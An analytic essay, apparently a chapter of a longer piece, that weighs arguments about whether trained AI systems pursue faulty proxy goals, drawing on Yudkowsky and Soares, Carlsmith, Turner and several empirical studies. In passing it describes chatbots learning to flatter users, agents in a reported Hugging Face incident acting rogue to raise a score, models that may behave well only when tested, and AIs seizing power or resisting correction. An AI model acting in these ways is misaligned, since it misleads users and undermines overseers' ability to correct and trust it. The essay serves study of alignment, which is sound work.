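Yudkowsky and Soares think they have a case where both happened. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. Our ancestors had more children when they were well nourished, and the sweet food around them was usually nourishing. Genes could not easily encode a concept of nutrition, because our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand one, but they could much more easily make sugar taste good. A taste for sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was a proxy for spreading genes.

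People later became clever enough to make new foods, including sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that sucralose satisfies the taste for sweetness without supplying what made that taste useful. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them became a big one after their technology improved.

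The analogy works best as an answer to two hopes. The first is that a clear enough training target will produce a system that pursues it. MIRI's *The Problem* replies that natural selection had about as simple and exact a target as possible, yet produced people who pursue many other things. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent system will adopt the target once it understands it. People now understand natural selection very well, but hardly anybody has changed their diet or family plans to spread more genes. Sucralose also fits the pattern of edge instantiation, because once people had more options, they found one that is very sweet but contains no nourishment.

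Yudkowsky and Soares give flattery as an example in AI. The judgements that developers use in training rarely distinguish answers that help people from answers that people call helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some chatbots have acquired a basic drive to flatter, which is most harmful when the user is close to psychosis.

Sucralose has not replaced food, which weakens the analogy. People also get hungry and learn from feeling ill, so their eating depends on several signals that partly correct one another. If a mind has many drives, one of them can move its behaviour away from the training target without making that behaviour entirely unrelated to the target. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people have had the relevant technology for only a short time.

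The critics mainly object that evolution and gradient training (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters, as in the robot's case) work differently. Natural selection had no designer, whereas developers choose the training data, look at the results and start again if they dislike them. On this view, animal breeding is a closer comparison. People who bred dogs for friendliness got friendly dogs, although nobody has bred an animal more intelligent than the breeder. Carlsmith, an AI researcher, adds that human beings had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection could not have made them care about it. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape its behaviour, so those concepts are already available.

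Another critic, Quintin Pope, objects to a different use of the comparison with evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against the claim that AI abilities will suddenly shoot up during training because human abilities did so in a short evolutionary time. Someone could accept his criticism and still worry about diverging proxies, as in the sweetener example.

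Yudkowsky and Soares agree that natural selection and gradient training differ, but think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that everything natural selection learned had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes at two bits per base. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available language model, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, roughly a thousand times as much. They suggest that the genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so genes made some people truly honest as a compact way to seem trustworthy. A model trained by gradient descent has room for such a guide. They also argue that a system can predict what friendly people will say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict drunken conversation without getting drunk.

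This is a reason to doubt that AI training will repeat the happier results of evolution. But the more the two processes differ, the less we can learn about AI from the case of sucralose. Human evolution shows that a capable mind can have goals that differ from its training target, but one example cannot show how often this happens. Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, paraphrases the argument as a claim that we can infer little from training about what a mind will want outside its training context. If so, we also can't be sure that the goals will be bad without the further premise that most goals leave nothing of value when a powerful system pursues them, which is edge instantiation again.

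### Failures that add up to no goal

A system with no stable goal would fail differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how many of a model's failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal and how many look like disorder. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

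Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. (The same identity gave the broom's score when it aimed at 100 litres.) They call variance divided by total error the model's error-incoherence. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a model writes code that must pass one test. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the result should be 1. If the model passes with probability p, its average result is p, so

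bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p) and error = 1 − p.

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

With a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that almost always succeeds gets a high figure because its few failures are exceptions to its usual behaviour. A high figure therefore means that a model's failures are inconsistent, not that it fails often.

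Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about safety. On every type of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were much more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones, so the arithmetic in the table cannot explain this result.

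Model size had a more mixed effect. As Qwen3 models grew, they became more accurate on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their errors on easy questions became more consistent, but errors on the hardest questions became less consistent, a trend Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step to the bottom of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

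Hägele and colleagues expect powerful AI to cause accidents that resemble industrial ones, but to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They reason that random errors build up over a long series of actions unless corrected, and that very few of the ways a complex system can behave amount to optimising one fixed quantity.

Their own results show that correction is possible. Averaging the answers of E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four attempts reduces it to 50%, and averaging 16 reduces it to 20%. An agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email, but it can check its work, and a group of agents can check one another's. Reinforcement learning also rewards agents that recover from mistakes, which the networks in the bowl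 experiment had no chance to practise.

Inconsistent results can also come from a consistent aim. A burglar who tries a different window every night and gets in one time in five has highly variable results but a stable goal. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack kept working towards a higher score for days. That is one incident, but it involved the long sequences of actions where the trend in *The Hot Mess of AI* would lead us to expect the most disorder.

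Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that matters most for the two predictions, which is that their tasks had clear right answers. Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective on average, or because the objective departs from what the designers want, and the second source was almost absent from these tasks. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, this source would come to dominate as more capable models eliminate the others. The decoupling prediction is about faulty proxies of this kind, and the two sides largely agree about them.

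### Consistent preferences and actual effort

*Utility Engineering* (2025) seems to contradict the hot mess picture. It claims that language models develop coherent value systems in training, and that these become more coherent with scale. The evidence comes from asking models which outcome they prefer in each of many pairs, then looking for numerical values (utilities) that would explain the choices.

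Coherence here means, among other things, that preferences are not circular. A model that chooses between each pair of three outcomes can answer in 2³ = 8 ways, two of which are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). Random answers would therefore be circular for a quarter of triples, so a much lower rate is evidence that something systematic guides the answers.

The two findings are compatible because a model can consistently prefer one outcome to another and still be erratic in pursuing it. Choosing between two described outcomes is quick, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most disorder in long tasks. Consistent answers also don't show that a model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Its training data contains a great deal about what people value, and its answers might reflect a consistent picture of that, although *Utility Engineering* argues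 that the values go beyond repeating biases in the data.

Yudkowsky argues that coherence should increase with power anyway. An agent with circular preferences would pay £1 to swap A for C, another £1 to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A, and would end up with A again, £3 poorer. A powerful agent would presumably stop doing this. Carlsmith is very sceptical of using such arguments to make predictions about real systems. The losses may be too small to matter compared with other weaknesses, and an agent can have consistent preferences at each moment without pursuing the same goal over time.

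How a system uses its abilities is more direct evidence. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities towards the goal it has been given. Success alone cannot measure this, because a model may fail through lack of ability. They therefore test several abilities separately, estimate how well the model could do on a task that combines them if it used them fully, and compare that estimate with how well it actually does.

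For example, suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from blocks of unknown height. Separate tests show that it can measure blocks accurately and can plan a tower when it knows the heights. If it uses both abilities fully, it should score 90, while random building would score 10. If it instead measures each block once, carelessly, and scores 70, it has used (70 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 75%, of its capability.

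Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This counts against treating those models as the tireless maximisers of the thought experiments. The models may still have had goals of their own, since a model that cared about something else might also put little effort into the task. Newer models may also behave differently. OpenAI's o3, released the same month as the paper, was already making considerable efforts to get high scores on METR's tasks.

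High effort is also ambiguous evidence about a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to behave well. The paper therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its actions.

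### Having a value without maximising one's own verdict

Even a strongly goal-directed agent might not behave as predicted. Turner argues that an agent which values something need not search for inputs that fool its own evaluation. For example, a father who wants his daughter to be happy judges plans by whether they seem likely to make her happy, and a clever enough trick could exploit flaws in his judgement. He could have himself hypnotised into believing that she is happy, and afterwards he would rate the outcome as highly as possible. But he rejects this plan because he can see beforehand that it would not make her any happier.

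The father uses his judgement to choose among plans, without trying to make its output as high as he can. If an AI's values worked the same way, they would not have to withstand a search for their worst errors, because the AI would have no reason to run one. Designers who try to build an evaluation with no exploitable flaws would then be solving a harder problem than they need to.

This deals with deliberate self-deception, but an agent can also fool itself by accident. The more plans the father compares, the more he will tend to overrate the one that looks best, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If the errors in his estimates are heavy-tailed, or larger for bad plans, a wider search can leave his daughter worse off.

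How widely a trained system will search is therefore important, and MIRI expects it to search very widely. Its researchers argue that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. Large projects keep running into obstacles, so a system that finishes them must be persistent and good at finding ways round what blocks it. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. Companies want AI that can complete long projects, so they will train and buy systems that search well.

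This is a strong reply for systems that compete on results, and models have become noticeably more persistent since Turner wrote. But it supports a weaker claim than edge instantiation needs. Building a bridge requires searching for ways to deal with bad weather and late deliveries, but not searching every conceivable plan for the one that the builder's evaluation rates highest. A builder who knew about the optimizer's curse would distrust a plan that looked a hundred times better than the rest. Stockfish's evaluation of positions has errors too, but losing games soon exposes them. Systems that get regular correction from the world can safely search hard. The danger is greatest when a project takes years or its results are hard to judge, because errors in the evaluation can then persist while the search continues.

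### Good behaviour on the cases that come up

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* in 2025, in a personal capacity, when he was about to join Anthropic. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if an AI has slightly wrong long-term goals and optimises them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He also finds it plausible that AIs will have strange motives. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power or resist correction, and that such systems do not need perfect values.

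Carlsmith thinks that rejecting bad actions is more like recognising cats in pictures than like finding the most cat-like of all possible images. An image classifier works differently from human vision, and it can be tricked by carefully designed images that would not trick any person. It still recognises most cats correctly, including in pictures unlike its training data. Finding the most cat-like possible image is a much harsher test, because it amounts to searching for the places where the classifier's concept of a cat is wrong.

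He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such an AI is safe if schmonesty also forbids the dangerous lies the AI has an opportunity to tell. Two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and still be trustworthy in daily life. Such rules also apply to actions, not to their long-term results. Someone who refuses to lie will refuse even if one lie now would prevent five later. An AI with such a rule would have no reason to take over the world to minimise lying.

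The weakness, as Carlsmith acknowledges, is that people will also want these systems to achieve difficult long-term results. Suppose an AI's filter fails to recognise one dangerous plan in 1,000, with each failure independent of the others. If the AI happens to come across ten dangerous plans in its work, the filter has a 99% chance of rejecting them all. But if the AI searches through 5,000 dangerous plans for a profitable one that passes the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Strong search turns the filter into another proxy, which is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Making the rule stricter creates a different problem, since an AI that gives honesty overwhelming weight may spend its time reducing the tiny chance that something it says is false.

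Carlsmith's hope therefore depends on limiting the number of dangerous options an AI has, mainly for systems of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. Developers might raise a system's capability only where it cannot do serious damage, then train and test it at its new level before giving it riskier work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen but denies that it must happen at every stage. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to reject power.

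Later events partly support each side. Carlsmith observed that when AIs had seriously misbehaved, it was mostly for understandable reasons, such as completing the task, and not in pursuit of an alien long-term goal. The Hugging Face attack fits that description. But the agents also took an opportunity for rogue behaviour, so the filter failed on inputs that actually came up.

### How to tell what a system seeks

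All three kinds of system can do equally well in training, so researchers have to create situations where the systems would act differently. The table gives the results expected if the system does not know it is being tested.

| Test | Seeks the reward | Seeks a correlate | Has no stable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the reward from the task and its correlates | Goes for the reward | Goes for the correlate, as in CoinRun | Varies with small details |
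| Convince the system that nobody will score its work | Makes much less effort | Carries on | No consistent change |
| Block the usual route | Finds another route to the reward | Finds another route to the correlate | Often gives up or drifts |
| Repeat a long task many times | Failures serve the same end | Failures serve the same end | Failures serve no common end |

The last test should compare what the failures achieve as well as how much they differ, or it will count the persistent burglar as disorganised. None of the tests is conclusive alone. If human approval determines the reward, a system that seeks approval may be almost impossible to distinguish from one that seeks reward. A capable reward-seeker may also recognise the experiment, and could then work just as hard on a supposedly unscored task. It would help if researchers could show that an internal representation of the score,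 or of something correlated with it, causes the system's choices.

Repeating these tests on successive models would show whether training for longer tasks makes systems more goal-directed, as MIRI expects, or whether their failures remain as scattered as Hägele and colleagues found. Once researchers know what a system seeks, they can test for edge instantiation by widening its options in a secure simulation, without changing its parameters, to include some extreme ways of getting more of what it seeks. If the system shows signs of having found extreme solutions that score better and are within its reach, but still chooses ordinary ones, it is not maximising in the way the prediction assumes.
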